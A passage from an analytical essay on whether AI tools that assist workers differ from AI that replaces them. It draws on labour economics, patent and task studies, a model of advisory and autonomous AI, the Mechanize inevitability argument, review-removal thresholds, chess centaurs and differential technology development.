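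Employment also depends on labour's share of costs. If labour were only half the cost of a report, halving the labour needed for each one would lower the price by 25%. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales would rise by a factor of about 1.54, too little to offset the labour saved, and employment would fall to 77 people. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 to keep all 100 in work. If the firms kept the whole saving and left the price unchanged, employment would halve whatever the elasticity.

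This helps explain why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry less about brilliant automation than about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace people but barely lower costs. How much a tool lowers costs depends partly on the tool, so even the number of jobs depends on the technology as well as the economy.

### What the design still affects

The calculation also leaves out who can do the remaining work. Suppose demand is elastic and the firms need 141 people. All 141 need training if the tool drafts the text and an inspector judges each defect, but the firms can hire almost anyone if the tool judges the defects and shows people where to point a camera. Employment grows by the same amount in both cases, but pay and the inspectors' control over their work may differ.

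Ride-hailing apps had roughly the second effect. They made it unnecessary to know a city's streets and, in many places, to own a taxi licence. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60% according to Acemoglu and colleagues, although the counts in their endnote (288,971 and 780,371) imply a rise of about 170%. Over the same period, drivers' average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the average for the whole economy as their expertise lost value.

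This is part of the best available reply to Tadepalli. Demand may largely determine how many jobs survive, but a tool's design affects what those jobs require. The economists give the example of Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed word processors but went on strike partly over AI. Both technologies save labour, but only AI threatens the skill studios pay screenwriters for, which is making up stories.

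The economists had also conceded, months before Tadepalli wrote, that pro-worker AI "is not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different vision for how to use technology. They compare two apps that direct low-paid workers. Empowerment Companion guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results by camera, aiming to build their confidence and independence. Amazon Flex hires delivery drivers, monitors them and dismisses them. The economists guess that the two apps differ little technologically and attribute the difference to intention. They can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion like Flex. They and Tadepalli seem to agree that the technology itself is not distinct, which counts heavily against treating the two kinds of AI as separate at the level of the model.

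Whether the direction of innovation has any predictable effect on workers is still disputed. A few well-chosen cases can't settle the question, since fertiliser and fibre optics support opposite conclusions.

### Measuring augmentation and automation

The most ambitious test, *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), compared the text of each American patent issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of every occupation. The first was the Census Bureau's list of detailed job titles, which indicate what an occupation produces. The second was a government dictionary of the tasks workers perform. A patent that closely resembled the titles counted as augmenting the occupation, and one that closely resembled the tasks counted as automating it. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails augmented the work of nail technicians, while a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear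 coat automated the work of laundries.

A patent could fall into both classes, or augment one occupation and automate another. For example, a method for storing confidential information augmented computer scientists' work and automated billing clerks' work.

Occupations with more augmenting patents also tended to have more automating ones, with a correlation of 0.63 for 1940–1980 and 0.74 for 1980–2018. But employment and total wages grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. To check whether the patents caused these changes or merely reflected them, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict where later patents would appear, and found the same pattern.

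This patent result is the best evidence for the economists' side. Two classes of patents aimed at similar occupations pushed employment in opposite directions, which should not happen if technology's effects on workers depended only on the economy. But "augmentation" here means improving or extending what an occupation produces, which is closer to creating new tasks than to speeding up old ones. The result therefore doesn't show that tools like an electric cable stripper protect jobs. Demand also had a separate effect, since competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new job titles even after controlling for exposure to augmenting patents. The patent data end in 2018, before modern general-purpose AI models.

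Three more recent studies classify tasks or occupations by what technology could do to them.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* places tasks on a single five-level scale, the Human Agency Scale, so a task that moves towards automation has to move away from augmentation. The researchers asked 1,500 workers what level they wanted for their tasks and 52 AI experts what level was feasible. For 47.5% of the 844 tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and workers in 47 of 104 occupations most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. The experts' ratings date from early 2025, so many tasks they thought needed a person may now need one less.

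In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model assess 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. The model first judged whether current technology could take over or reorganise a substantial part of each task. If so, it labelled the task as suited to replacing labour, suited to supporting it, or open to either. For roughly 45% to 55% of those tasks, the technology could support or replace labour, depending mainly on workers' abilities and how managers organised the work. The same task could also have different labels in different countries.

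Those results support Tadepalli's view for only about half of the exposed tasks. Tasks suited only to replacement outnumbered those suited only to support in every country. In staff scheduling, for example, software can replace much of the routine work once a firm has recorded everyone's availability. In food-safety monitoring, it can flag risks, but people still have to judge them and answer for the outcome. The labels are one model's judgements of what is feasible and don't measure changes in jobs or wages. Garg and colleagues found that their scores improved predictions of which technologies firms use, but a firm can use a technology without replacing anyone, so this only indirectly supports the split between replacing and supporting labour.

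*Augmented Human Capital* (Espinal Maya, 2026) seems to find the reverse of the patent study. An AI model scored how much generative AI could amplify people's work in each task. Across some 430 Colombian occupations, the average scores correlated at −0.79 with a measure of automation. The paper calls augmentation and automation "opposing dimensions".

However, the automation measure predates generative AI. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how likely computers were to take over each occupation, and they gave high scores to much routine and manual work. The correlation mostly shows that generative AI can help with jobs once forecast to be safe from automation. The index of how much AI could help workers also has correlations of +0.86 and +0.79 with two measures of exposure to AI, so the occupations AI could help most tend to be those where it can do the most. A fairer test would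 compare the index with estimates of how far generative AI itself could replace people.

| Study | What it classifies | Can the same item be both? | Do the two go together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | Patents, by their links to occupations | Yes | Yes, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.74 |
| *Future of Work with AI Agents* | Tasks, on one line from H1 to H5 | No | No, because of how the scale works |
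| Garg and colleagues | Tasks within a country | Yes | Yes, for about half of exposed tasks |
| Espinal Maya | Occupations, by AI's potential to amplify them | Yes | No, at −0.79, but against an older kind of automation |

A bookkeeper's job shows how several of these answers could be true at once. Suppose AI can enter invoices on its own and can also help the bookkeeper advise a client who is short of cash. An index of whole occupations would score bookkeeping high for both automation and augmentation. A single scale from automation to augmentation would put the invoices near one end and the advice near the other. If the firm could have AI either draft the advice for the bookkeeper or send it directly to the client, the Atlas would count that task as open to either augmentation or automation.

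The positive correlations don't establish that work on AI that augments workers spills over into AI that displaces them. Autor and colleagues suggest that when an occupation's output becomes more valuable, inventors have more reason both to improve it and to produce it with less labour. They also admit that their method may not cleanly separate augmentation patents from automation patents. Still, anyone who funds tools to augment a valuable profession should expect others to be working on automating it.

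### When an AI can advise but not work alone

The economic model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) gives the design of AI a clearer role. In the May 2025 revision, people differ in knowledge, measured as the share of problems they can solve. Some become workers, who take on whatever problem comes up, and others become solvers, who help with the problems workers can't solve. Helping takes up solvers' time, so firms try to keep their most knowledgeable people away from routine work.

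Ide and Talamàs then introduce AI agents that all have the same knowledge, with plenty of computing power to run them. Autonomous AI can be a worker or a solver. Non-autonomous AI has the same knowledge but can only be a solver, so it can give advice but can't start work on its own.

The restriction changes who gains. In one of the paper's illustrations, the AI can solve 85% of problems, and helping with a problem takes half the time a person has for the whole job. Someone who can't solve any problems alone needs help every time, so one AI agent can support two such people, and each produces 0.85 units on average.

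If the AI is autonomous, the agent could produce 0.85 units working alone, so renting it costs 0.85. The two workers produce 1.70 between them, which leaves 0.85 after the rent, or 0.425 each. If the AI can't work alone, there is more computing power than anyone can use and the rent falls to zero. Competition between firms then gives each worker the full 0.85, so the same knowledge is worth twice as much to the least knowledgeable worker when the AI can only advise.

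The most knowledgeable people instead prefer autonomous AI, which can do routine work for them and bring them only the hard problems. An AI adviser does no routine work and may compete with them as a source of help. Total output is also higher with autonomous AI, because limiting AI to advice leaves some computing power idle. Ide and Talamàs conclude that a government deciding whether to limit autonomy faces a trade-off between output and equality.

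The model changes one property of the AI and keeps the people and their knowledge the same, so this is evidence against the view that only the economy matters. The economy also has a large role in the model. The same autonomous AI might know about as much as a routine worker in a rich country and about as much as an expert in a poorer one. It would then move people from routine work into problem-solving in the first country, and do the reverse in the second.

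The model is theoretical and assumes that firms can always sell what they produce, so it leaves out the weak demand that puts farmworkers out of work in Tadepalli's example. It also assumes that the AI can solve fewer problems than the most knowledgeable people can. If the AI could solve every problem, it would make those people worse off.

The restriction would also be hard to maintain, whether it came from technical limits or from regulation. Turning a capable adviser into an agent may take only a short program, and the same restriction that helps the least knowledgeable workers gives firms an incentive to do it. In the illustration, a firm that let idle advisers work alone would get 0.85 units of output from free computing power.

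Real products don't fit neatly into the two types, either. Ide and Talamàs cite several experiments in which AI assistants helped the least skilled workers most, as their model predicts for AI that only advises. They also cite a study of American job advertisements, in which openings for entry-level office jobs fell after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while openings for executives rose. They take this as a sign that firms treat AI more as a basic co-worker. Other changes in the economy may have contributed. But ChatGPT at the time only responded to what users typed. If it reduced junior hiring, it did so by letting senior staff do junior work themselves, so a product that only advises its user can still replace someone else.

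### What wages and jobs leave out

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pay, employment or whether labour can be replaced. These matter for agency, because people with money and a secure job have more freedom to choose and refuse. But they don't always change in step with agency, and sometimes they move in the opposite direction.

Workplace surveillance can reduce agency without eliminating any jobs. At Teleperformance, a large call-centre company, software has analysed video from employees' homes in Colombia. It logged people as idle if they didn't use the keyboard or mouse within a set time, and sent managers screenshots when it detected someone eating at their desk or looking at a phone. An employee could keep the same job and salary under this system but have far less control over their working day. Acemoglu and colleagues add that employers who can enforce compliance have less reason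 to motivate people with better pay, so wages might later fall too.

Workers can also gain in ways that their wages don't show. Food couriers in China often have to phone customers to get into a building, which is difficult for couriers with impaired hearing. One delivery platform added a tool that turns their typed words into speech and the customer's speech into text. Couriers with impaired hearing had received worse customer reviews than other couriers, and the tool closed the gap. Even if the platform later cut pay for all couriers, these couriers would still be able to do something they couldn't do before.

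The survey in *Future of Work with AI Agents* comes closer to measuring agency because it asked people which work they want to keep. Workers were positive about automating 46.1% of their tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media the figure was only 17.1%, and several people wanted help with everything except making the work itself. If an employer automated a designer's drawing and left them the invoicing, the designer might earn as much as before, and payroll data wouldn't show that they had lost the decisions they cared about most. The survey is limited too, since people can't easily judge tools they haven't used.

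Income is an especially poor measure if the concern is gradual disempowerment. Tadepalli wants economic policy to focus on sharing AI's gains with workers, and generous payments could protect living standards even if most jobs disappeared. But people living on those payments couldn't strike, and they would depend on a government that no longer relied on taxing their work. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of dependence.

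## Do tools that assist people turn into systems that replace them?

A tool that helps a worker today may be able to do the whole job in a few years, even if its builders didn't want to replace anyone. If assistance always leads to replacement, amplifying AI is only an early stage of displacing AI, and anyone who funds assistants also helps fund the systems that will replace workers.

### The case that automation is inevitable

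The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, expect this outcome. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, consider it a false choice whether to build agents that automate entire jobs or tools that assist people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People discover technologies in a more or less fixed order, because each one depends on earlier ones.
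2. Societies can't permanently refuse a technology that gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage.
3. AI that does a job alone has such an advantage over AI that assists a person, because the person is a bottleneck.
4. So people will build AI that fully replaces human labour, whatever anyone would prefer.

They grant that AI will augment people for a while, but only because its abilities are still limited.

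They cite near-simultaneous inventions as evidence of a fixed order. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. Societies without any contact also converged. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, they had irrigated farms, street grids, currency and a professional army, much as Spain did.

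They compare nuclear power with nuclear weapons to explain when countries can refuse a technology. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, but nothing could substitute for the weapons, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They address an apparent counterexample, the world's going without human cloning, by arguing that cloning would take many decades to give anyone an advantage.

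To explain the bottleneck, they compare two ways of cleaning rooms. If human cleaners used vacuums or robotic arms, every room would still need a person in it. A humanoid robot could clean a room alone, so a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same logic applies to nearly every job.

Mechanize would profit from this future, and its founders end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. That is a good reason to check their argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

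### Which steps hold up?

Drago, whose company sells a rival vision of personal AI, calls this view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. He argues that technology doesn't develop in a fixed order, pointing out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The Incas loaded cargo onto llamas but never had them pull carts. Greek craftsmen built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

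These cases seem enough to refute a strict order. Simultaneous inventions are also weaker evidence than they look, because a list of them leaves out everything nobody thought to invent. But the Aztecs support Barnett and colleagues in one respect. They did without many European technologies only until an army that had them arrived, so a society may be able to choose its own path only while no rival takes advantage of its choice.

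The claim about overwhelming advantages therefore matters more than the claim about order. Drago objects that the claim about advantages can't be falsified, because its defenders can call an advantage decisive whenever a technology spreads and not decisive whenever a society does without it. The objection is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues offer tests that don't depend on the outcome, such as whether a technology has close substitutes and how soon it brings benefits. But they never specify how large or quick the advantage has to be, so it is hard to name an event that would prove them wrong.

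Drago's main example of successful steering is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported it before it could compete with fossil fuels, and it can now compete on cost. This shows that people can speed up a technology's development. But solar panels and coal plants supply the same electricity, and Barnett and colleagues already accept that societies can choose between close substitutes. They disagree with Drago about whether AI that assists people can remain a close substitute for AI that works alone, and the history of energy can't settle that question.

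Even nuclear weapons are a mixed example. Several countries built them, but the world's stockpile is far below its Cold War peak, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Barnett and colleagues allow that people may be able to delay a decisive technology or regulate its use. This concession matters a great deal for human agency, because the same AI can amplify or displace that agency depending on how people use the technology.

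Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that humanity coordinates poorly today but could get better at making joint decisions, and could then choose which technologies to pursue. If so, past failures to restrain technology are an uncertain guide to the future. This is a good objection to calling automation inevitable, but a weaker reason to think it unlikely, because better coordination is still mostly a hope and *Gradual Disempowerment* itself describes strong incentives to replace people.

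Drago also argues that a company wouldn't need to recruit anyone if its cause were inevitable. This argument is less convincing, because Barnett and colleagues think people can affect how soon automation arrives, and they are recruiting people to speed it up.

The bottleneck is the best-supported step in the argument, and Gwern used much the same reasoning against tool AI. But cleaning a room is a favourable example, because it is easy to tell when a room is clean and few people value doing the cleaning. The cleaner loses work, but the householder may gain time and still make all the decisions about the house. A head teacher's job, by contrast, consists partly of deciding what a good education is, and it isn't clear that making this decision a thousand times faster would give a school an overwhelming advantage.

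Despite these objections, a conditional version of the argument holds. If AI can do a job about as well without a person as with one, and nothing stops a firm's competitors from removing the person, the firm will be under pressure to do the same. How soon this happens depends on how reliable the AI has to be.

### When it pays to remove the reviewer

Acemoglu and colleagues think that automatic systems need to be nearly flawless, which should protect many workers. One of their examples is an AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish. A shopkeeper who received the same suggestions from an AI adviser could have ignored them.

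A small calculation shows how this protection can wear away. Suppose AI decides warranty claims for a manufacturer. A person reviews each decision for $5 and catches every error, and an error that nobody catches costs the manufacturer $200. If p is the share of decisions with an error, a claim costs $5 with the reviewer and an average of 200p dollars without. Removing the reviewer pays if

200p < 5, or p < 2.5%

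The reviewer saves the manufacturer $3 per claim when the assistant's error rate is 4%, but costs $3 more per claim than the errors would when the rate is 1%. A more accurate version of the same assistant can therefore replace the reviewer without a redesign, once the manufacturer stops paying for the review.

The threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, so it varies enormously with the stakes.

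| Cost of an uncaught error | Removing a $5 review pays below an error rate of |
|---|---|
| $10 | 50% |
| $200 | 2.5% |
| $20,000 | 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000 |
| $5 million | 0.0001%, or 1 in a million |

Automation therefore has to be "nearly flawless" in surgery, but not where mistakes cost little. A firm may also count only its own share of the losses from mistakes. If customers bore $160 of each $200 error, the manufacturer would lose only $40 and would gain from removing the reviewer at any error rate below 12.5%.

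Real reviewers miss some errors, which makes it easier to justify removing them. A reviewer who catches only 80% of errors is no longer worth $5 once the error rate falls below about 3.1%. People also tend to pay less attention when errors are rare, so a better tool can make its reviewer less useful both by leaving fewer errors to catch and by making the reviewer more likely to miss them.

The manufacturer could also have people review only the claims the tool flags as doubtful. Suppose 2% of decisions contain errors, and the tool can flag a tenth of all claims and catch nine-tenths of the errors. Reviewing only the flagged claims costs $0.50 when averaged over all claims, and the uncaught errors cost another $0.40. The total of $0.90 per claim is much less than the $4 for no review or the $5 for full review. People would still decide the most doubtful claims, but the manufacturer would need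 only about a tenth as many reviewers.

The manufacturer also has to know the error rate before it can act. If reviewers found 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3%, which is on both sides of the threshold. More reviews would narrow the range, so the reviewers' work would supply the evidence for removing them. After they left, the manufacturer would find it harder to notice if a new product or a new kind of fraud pushed the error rate up again.

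### How work becomes training data

Reviewers' corrections can also help make errors rarer. When a reviewer changes a decision, the software can store the claim, the AI's answer and the reviewer's answer. A developer can then fine-tune the model on these records to give the corrected answer the first time. The next version needs fewer corrections, and the error rate falls closer to the level at which review costs more than it saves.

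The same could happen with the AMT Assistant. Every time a technician rejected its diagnosis and found the real fault, the record would contain expertise that the Automator lacked. Approvals would be less useful, because a click on "approve" shows little about what the technician checked. If technicians approved most things without looking, the records as a whole would be less useful too.

In April 2026, Meta told staff that it was installing software on US employees' computers to collect AI training data by recording their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional screenshots. According to internal memos quoted in Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the data would help build agents that could perform work tasks autonomously. A spokesperson told Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and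 keystrokes to train AI tools*, that the aim was to build agents to help people with everyday computer tasks. Both descriptions could be true, because a recording of someone using a dropdown menu is equally useful for either purpose.

Meta said it wouldn't use the data for anything else, and told employees they could help just by doing their daily work. At the time, it was preparing to cut up to 20% of its workforce. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a new team of around 2,000 employees would use the recordings to build AI tools. Meta told managers that joining was mandatory, and said those who joined would be safe from the layoffs.

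After employees resisted and more than 1,500 people signed a petition, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). On 22 June, Meta paused the programme after sensitive data became visible to the whole company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). It was still suspended in September.

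These reports are good evidence that a large company saw its employees' work as material for building autonomous agents. They don't show that the method works, since none describes an agent that learned from the recordings and took over someone's job. Unlike in the story about reviewers, Meta recorded ordinary computer use, whether or not an AI assistant was involved. A firm that never gave its staff an assistant could still collect data for replacing them, so refusing to build amplifying tools wouldn't prevent that data collection.

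### What happened to human and engine teams in chess

People have tested human and AI teams in chess for longer than in almost any other field, and the results are easy to measure. The former world champion Garry Kasparov introduced this kind of team play, called advanced chess, in 1998. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments were open to people, chess programs called engines, and teams of both, called centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently came first, even though the best engines were already stronger than any person.

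The advantage of freestyle entrants over engines depends on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the moves of freestyle entrants with those of engines playing alone in the same years, using a stronger engine from 2013 as the benchmark. Freestyle entrants had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the benchmark engine's top-ranked moves, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than those of the engines playing alone.

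The advantage faded as engines improved. Shoresh and Loewenstein examined why by simulating teams that paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose between them.

Teamwork helped a great deal when the partners were similar in strength. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as a half, Maia alone scored 0.40 against a separate engine and Leela alone scored 0.35, but together they scored 0.54 with a manager trained for the purpose. The researchers then paired the same Maia with increasingly strong versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. The team kept a small advantage over Leela alone at first, but lost it in the two most unequal pairings.

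They also tested an imaginary manager with advance knowledge of how both partners and the opponent would respond, and it still achieved considerable gains in the most unequal teams. The weaker partner therefore sometimes had the better move, but no realistic manager could reliably tell when. This suggests how someone could have something to contribute and still be better left out of the decision, though Maia only imitates a person, and a human expert might know their own strengths better.

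Correspondence chess players have days to consider each move and may use engines, so they all have access to strong assistance. Before engines mattered, Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship by three points, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In the 34th final, which began in December 2024, 54% of the games had finished when Tani (2026) wrote the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, and all the finished games were draws. People no longer seem to add enough to their engines to beat one another. The draws don't prove that people add nothing, because even a perfect player might be unable to beat a modern engine.

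However, chess is weaker support for Mechanize's thesis than it first appears. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, a year before he introduced advanced chess, so engines could play alone before they became tournament partners. The person's contribution shrank because the engines improved, not because anyone turned an assistant into an autonomous player.

In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) explain that a person playing with a much stronger engine has few chances to improve its moves and many to spoil them. They think the human role shifted instead to choosing, configuring and directing engines. They cite a 2023 tournament study by Krakowski and colleagues, which found that once players had strong engines, ordinary chess skill predicted results less well and skill at setting up the engines mattered more. The long run of draws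 in the correspondence final suggests that the advantage from setting up engines well may also be temporary.

### Are people and AI better together?

Beating one's own unaided performance is different from beating the AI. Ciancarini and Pareschi write P(H) for a person's performance, P(A) for the AI's and P(H + A) for the team's, and define two gains:

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

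Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI system 80%, and the two together 76%. The AI improves the doctor's accuracy by 6 percentage points (augmentation), but the pair is 4 points less accurate than the AI alone (a synergy of −4 points). A hospital that cared only about accuracy would therefore do better to use the AI by itself.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that people performed better on average with AI than without it, but that human-AI teams had no average advantage over the better of the person or the AI working alone. This weakens the case that people will keep their jobs because collaboration outperforms automation. In some experiments the person was better than the AI, so the finding doesn't show that AI alone was usually best. The AI systems were also much weaker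 than today's. Better AI could help people more, but it would also be harder for a team to outperform.

Official US hurricane forecasts combine the judgement of human forecasters with guidance from Google DeepMind's model and other tools. In Lowry's 2026 comparison, which covered storms through early September, DeepMind's model alone beat the official forecasts on storms' paths and about matched them on strength, so synergy was negative for paths and close to zero for strength.

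Coding gives more reason for optimism about teams, since people with more expertise got more work out of Claude Code per instruction. But Anthropic's data didn't include a comparison with Claude working alone, so we can't tell from it whether people and Claude together did better than Claude would have by itself. Such comparisons are rare even in chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of recent chess studies, and only seven of those groups examined whether people and AI complement each other.

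### From code completion to agents

Software is a clearer case of an assistant becoming a system that can work alone. GitHub Copilot went from completing lines of code to handling whole problems in about four years. Both depend on predicting good code, so the developers could build the agent without abandoning the assistant. By the progress test, the assistant and the agent were hardly separate technologies.

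Software probably moved faster than other fields because it has public records of how programmers work and because developers can test programs automatically. These tests catch many errors with little effort before they do harm, and developers can use the results to train better models. Few such tests exist for the work of nurses or teachers.

Programmers have mostly moved from writing code to specifying and checking it. Anthropic and the software company Linear have experimented with agents that find and fix bugs automatically. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, these agents work better than almost anyone would have expected until recently, but a person still has to review the code before it ships. We would expect that review from the threshold, because one bad change can bring down a service for millions of users.

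A company can keep reviewers and still need far fewer people. Gergely describes a start-up with 70 engineers that assigns one engineer to each project. That engineer presumably controls much more than before, and colleagues who might once have shared the project have no say in it.

In January 2026, Meta's leaders planned to make a similar change quickly, cutting many teams by 60% and having three to five people and AI do the work of 10 to 20. Meta dismissed about 10% of its staff in May but called off planning for a larger round in November. *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) attributes the retreat to AI that wasn't good enough. Gergely's account, which draws on Reuters reporting, also describes employees in open revolt.

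Gergely adds that some teams lost 30% to 40% of their members and struggled to cope. The people who left took knowledge of Meta's systems with them. Small teams also have trouble covering holidays and illness, and he estimates that sharing emergency duty properly takes at least six engineers. Better models might remove some of these obstacles, so the plan could still work. But the episode shows that a company can believe it has crossed the threshold when it hasn't, and that employees can affect what happens next.

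### Where people have stayed

People still play chess more than 25 years after Deep Blue's victory. Ordinary tournaments ban engines because players and spectators want a contest between people. Even in correspondence chess, entries for the preliminary stage of the world championship rose by about 23% in 2026. The bottleneck argument is weak here because even a thousand games between engines would not give these people what they want. The same may be true of some teaching, care and live performance, but probably not of warranty claims.

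In other jobs, high stakes and rules have kept people from being replaced. Autopilots have flown airliners for decades, yet regulators still require two pilots on large passenger aircraft. A crash costs so much that even a very small chance of preventing one can justify a pilot's salary, and passengers and regulators may demand a pilot even when that chance is too small to justify the salary.

People can keep their role in a task without keeping control of it. A correspondence chess player who plays whatever the engine recommends still enters every move but no longer decides any of them. Airline pilots have kept more control, because they can take over from the autopilot and regularly practise doing so.

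Long-distance airliners once carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer in addition to the pilots. Better instruments first made these specialists' work easier, then allowed two pilots to do it all, so airliners no longer needed the other crew members.

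## Can development be steered towards AI that amplifies human agency?

Differential development means speeding up beneficial or protective technologies relative to harmful ones. For human agency, this would mean speeding up AI that helps people decide and act, relative to AI that takes over from them. Whether this can work depends partly on which tests of separability the two kinds of AI pass, and partly on whether a strategy targets the models or how people use them.

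### From city walls to d/acc

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development: Speeding up to slow down disasters?* suggests that the Mohists of ancient China made one of the earliest attempts to steer technological development. They tried to make aggressive war impractical by teaching cities how to defend themselves.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the modern strategy "differential technological development". He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and no ban would be completely effective. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but it would be useless against self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere after a single escape. People can still influence how fast technologies develop,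 and perhaps in what order. Governments could, for example, promote vaccines, protective gear and sensors while trying to delay biological weapons.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, apply the idea to portfolios of technologies. They want funders and regulators to favour defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes, such as low-emission sources of energy. This requires foreseeing a technology's effects and changing its timing relative to others. They find that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can still be useful after a harmful technology has started spreading.

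Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a wider audience in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He called his version "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised or differential. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he described a picture from the essay in which a boy with a bear behind him stands where a road forks towards a bright castle and a dark one. The boy can't stay where he is, but he also has to choose the right road. The essay inspired the company Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for defensive start-ups, which paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000.

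Buterin fears both AI that nobody controls and a totalitarian world government armed with AI. Anyone who wants to protect human agency should therefore be careful about how they steer AI development, because an authority powerful enough to decide which AI the whole world may build could itself take many decisions away from people.

These versions of differential development rely on different kinds of separability.

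| What to speed up | A possible counterpart for human agency | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Protective technologies, as in Bostrom | AI delegates that bargain for people | Progress on the delegates must not equally improve the systems they bargain against |
| Substitutes, as in Sandbrink and colleagues | The AMT Assistant in place of the Automator | Work on the Assistant must not equally improve the Automator, and converting one into the other must be costly |
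| Safety technologies, also in Sandbrink and colleagues | An approval step built into an agent | Removing the step must be costly, but the agent can use the same model as any other |
| Decentralised defence, as in d/acc | Models that people run on their own computers | Someone must be able to tell which technologies favour defenders, and attackers must gain less from them |

The essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether there could be technologies that work only when someone is using them for defence. An equivalent for agency would be AI that works only while it amplifies someone's agency without displacing anyone else's. It is hard to see how a general model could do this, because a model that drafts a reply to a customer usually can't tell whether it is helping an employee or has replaced one.

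### How much spillover is too much?

Work on AI that amplifies human agency may be worth doing even if it also improves AI that displaces human agency. The following numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has a scale for measuring either capability.

Suppose amplifying capability is 1 and displacing capability is 4. A research project adds 1 to amplifying capability, and its spillover adds s to displacing capability. The gap between the two was 3, and the ratio of amplifying to displacing capability was 1/4. After the project,

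gap = (4 + s) − 2 = 2 + s

ratio = 2 / (4 + s)

The gap narrows only if s is below 1, but the ratio improves whenever s is below 4.

| Spillover, s | Gap afterwards (3 before) | Ratio afterwards (0.25 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.22 |

A project with a spillover of 2 therefore improves the ratio but widens the gap. Whether a foundation should fund it depends on the foundation's goal. The gap matters more if employers will choose between a person with an assistant and a system that works alone according to which gets more done. The ratio matters more if the foundation wants amplifying tools to make up a larger share of what AI can do. Someone who mainly wanted to delay the point at which displacing AI reaches some dangerous level, say 6, would object to any spillover.

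Bostrom considers advances that help offence and defence equally to be neutral for security. "Equally" could mean by the same amount or by the same proportion. If one capability starts at 1 and the other at 4, adding 1 to both leaves the gap at 3 but raises the ratio from 0.25 to 0.4, while doubling both leaves the ratio at 0.25 but widens the gap to 6.

The gap also depends on the units. If researchers measured displacing capability in units half as large, its starting value would be 8 and every spillover would double, so a project with a spillover of 0.7 would go from narrowing the gap to widening it. The result of the ratio test would be the same in either unit, because it depends only on which capability grows by the larger percentage.

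The true spillover also depends on what other developers would have done. If a rival would have made the same displacing progress six months later, the project is responsible only for that progress arriving six months sooner. Developers can easily abuse this argument, since each of them can make it about the others.

Spillovers probably vary a great deal in practice. Better fault diagnosis helps the Automator about as much as the Assistant, while the training that Suh and colleagues studied mostly changed how an assistant engaged with people. A funder who wanted a low s would therefore look for work more like that training.

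### Grants and prizes

Acemoglu and colleagues want the US government to fund research on AI that supports good decisions and learning. Until recently the government paid for about a fifth of American research and development, and it spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. But industry hired close to 70% of American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, so publicly funded researchers may have little influence over the leading models. They could have more influence over how people work with those models, which is much cheaper to study.

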